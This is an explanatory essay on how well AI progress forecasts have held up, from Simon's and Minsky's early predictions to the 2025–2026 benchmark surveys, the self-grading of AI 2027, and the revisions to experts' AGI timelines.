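In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell. He said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The two men expected enormous changes within about ten years (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They predicted, for example, that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade, but that took until 1997.

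In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", according to RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020). AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces the sentence to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. He was predicting something close to the survey milestone HLMI by 1985. The best AI on the market that year configured computer orders.

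Marvin Minsky of MIT allowed even less time, according to "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person", an article about a robot in Life on 20 November 1970. Its writer, the journalist Darrach (1970), reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". That prediction was wrong, as was Minsky's own from 1967, that researchers would substantially solve the problem "within a generation". The 1967 prediction is better evidence of his considered view, because the 1970 one is a reporter's record of a conversation.

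Some early researchers thought it would be fairly easy to find out how the human mind works and copy it, according to Open Philanthropy (2016). They had no measured trend to extend. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power to predict computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Computers became about as fast as he expected, but that speed did not give them humanlike abilities.

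Moravec's forecast appears in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a catalogue that classes each entry as falsified or still open. It has no category for predictions that came true, so it can't show how often forecasters are wrong. Its grading is also debatable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and the catalogue marks him wrong because the number of radiologists has grown. That growth is good evidence against his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't measure how well AI reads scans.

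Some sceptics of AI were wrong too. In the year Simon made his twenty-year forecast, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that no chess program could play even amateur chess. RealClearHistory notes that this was true at the time, but that many philosophical arguments against AI from that period later proved wrong.

Company leaders have missed deadlines too. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving programme, said in 2015 that his team was working to ensure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. In 2020, driverless rides were still a limited service in parts of Phoenix. In 2017, Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, expected computers to beat people on IQ tests within a year.

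AI company leaders' best-known predictions from early 2025 are still open. 80,000 Hours reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and that Dario Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three. Those periods end between early 2027 and early 2030. Redwood Research expected Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to be clearly false by mid-2027.

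### Forecasts that came too late

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. When he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

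LEAP's experts made a similar mistake about METR's time horizon, over a much shorter period. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

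Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which was METR's original long-run estimate. At the more recent pace of one doubling about every four months, 1.5 hours would grow to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts seem to have given the older trend a lot of weight, whether or not they did the calculation.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054. The previous year's respondents had expected AI to solve a famous open problem in 27 years, so the expected date had not moved closer. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution found by AI to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe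 how fluids flow. A certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

The researchers' median of 2054 did not rule out 2026, so a single early result cannot prove their forecast unreasonable. But forecasters who gave explicit probabilities also did badly. Todd put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Events with an accurate 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times.

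| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
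| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and these were too low because AI stayed on the new trend. His time horizon forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was more accurate. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may even prove too high.

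### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while. Someone who predicted slow progress on benchmarks and a calm economy would have been wrong only about the benchmarks.

Some forecasters also predicted benchmark scores accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluated 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, even though the best score was 2% when the survey opened and 24% soon afterwards. This group expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026.

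| Question, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

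The group's revenue forecast was about half the true figure, and its forecast for public concern was about three times too high. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Even if the forecasters had known the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion and expected it to triple, they would have predicted $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

Most of these people came through a newsletter and social media accounts about AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The forecasts of those who expected it after 2030 scored slightly better than those of people who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Accurate benchmark forecasts also would not show who is right about general AI. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because only one of them thinks the scores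 measure progress towards it. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes many numerical predictions for specific dates, so its authors could check them against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the pace of progress on each measure with the pace in the scenario, and found that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted.

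That figure combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation by October 2025, while the scenario's leading company reached it in June.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Averages across categories gave 58–66%, while the mean of all the individual predictions was 75% and their median was 84%. The authors consider the category averages a better guide. For METR's time horizon, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, which makes the forecast look accurate, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error and makes the forecast look far too fast.

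The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scenario's authors estimated that AI's speed-up of research was at only 17% of their prediction. One of them replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall figure to 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method. They had new data, but they had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. That would remove the miss on SWE-bench, so part of the rise may come from scoring a different set of predictions. They also reported that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and that leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. The biggest numerical miss was public attention to AI, though they doubt that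 the survey they used measures it well.

To turn a pace into a date, start from the scenario's publication in April 2025. It has AI automating coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later, and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become 32:

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
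| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The method assumes that events will keep following the forecast's path at a constant fraction of its speed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this assumption would be wrong because computing power and staff would grow more slowly. Using their model, they moved the period between coding automation and superintelligence to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

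By November the research speed-up, which had been the weakest part of the scenario, had apparently become one of the strongest. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their calculation uses a new estimate at one company, so it isn't directly comparable with the 17%, but it shows that an early grade is weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecast of accelerating progress.

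### Dates that moved later and then earlier

While grading the scenario, its authors kept changing their own forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for TED-AI up to January 2026, and the group's April update moved them about a year and a half earlier:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
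|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 every author put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% or more. The recent changes in their forecasts are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 by April 2025.

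Forecasters can have good reason to change their forecasts. If they expected the next evidence to push their date later, they should already have moved it, so good forecasts should move in both directions. Too much movement is still a bad sign. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the squared changes in a well-made forecast, added up until the answer is known, should average p(1 − p). Starting from 40%, that average is 0.24. The published medians are too few for a real test, but in an invented example, a forecaster who drops from 40% to 20% and then rises to 55% already has a total of about 0.16. A few such swings are normal, but a long series of them would mean that the forecaster was reacting to noise.

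Of the forecast revisions, the one in April 2026 is the easiest to justify as an honest response to new evidence. It followed new measurements of several models, a revised version of METR's task set, and the rapid growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. All three pointed towards faster progress.

Some other revisions reflect changes in the model more than changes in AI. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 version put coding automation three to five years later than the previous version had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Less than a year later, METR found a speed-up of this kind that was much larger than was likely under the model. The project had corrected real mistakes, but the corrections moved its forecast further from what happened.

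Other forecasters shifted in the same way. During 2025, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033. 80,000 Hours attributes the wider shift partly to disappointment that models trained to reason about mathematics and code did not become equally good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. In January 2026, its host said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. A month later, he said that expert opinion had reversed and had probably swung too far in both directions.

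Tadepalli thinks people are now reacting too strongly to signs of acceleration and too weakly to evidence against it. He points to OpenAI's survey of its researchers, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep current AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. By his calculation, that implies current AI makes their work only about 1.3 times as fast as it would be with GPT-5.2. This figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, but it is still far below the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's informal polls.

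The two readings are compatible. The forecasters publish their mistakes and revise their dates both earlier and later, as honest forecasters do, but modest changes to their model's uncertain inputs shift its forecast by years. Their November dates deserve less confidence than their April ones because the November dates depend more on a single report.

### From missed benchmarks to a date for AGI

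Even if experts were decades late about mathematics, it doesn't follow that they are probably decades late about general AI. One reason is that Todd's examples are not independent. FrontierMath scores, the time horizon and AI revenue all rose quickly partly because the faster trend that began in 2024 continued. Anyone who expected that trend to fade would have underestimated all three, so the many errors may reflect only one or two surprises.

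Predicting when general AI will arrive also requires judging how much progress is still needed. Suppose a forecaster starts from an ECI score of 160, thinks general AI needs 300, and expects seven points a year, which gives 20 years. If the index rises by 14 points a year, the wait falls to ten years. But the forecaster may see models with very high scores fail at ordinary office work and decide that general AI needs 440, which makes it 20 years again. Moravec misjudged how much progress was needed, and better benchmark forecasts would not have prevented that error.

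Anyone who predicted a late date because they expected slow progress in mathematics or programming still has reason to move it earlier after the recent misses. The misses are much weaker evidence against someone who expected those gains but thinks jobs also require learning from experience, or data that AI companies lack. Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, accepts that people who expect it have forecast AI's abilities better than many of their critics. He thinks the best remaining objections are about how fast and how much AI will change the world, but he considers none of them decisive.

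Nobody can yet score a forecast with a median of 2050, and doing so will remain hard for many years. The forecasts for 2027 are the first in this debate that can be tested soon. For example, one person might give TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and another might give it 5%. If it arrives by then, the evidence will favour the first forecast by ten to one, but if it doesn't, the evidence will favour the second by only 1.9 to one (0.95 / 0.5). The absence of TED-AI at the end of 2027 would therefore count against the early forecasts without refuting them.
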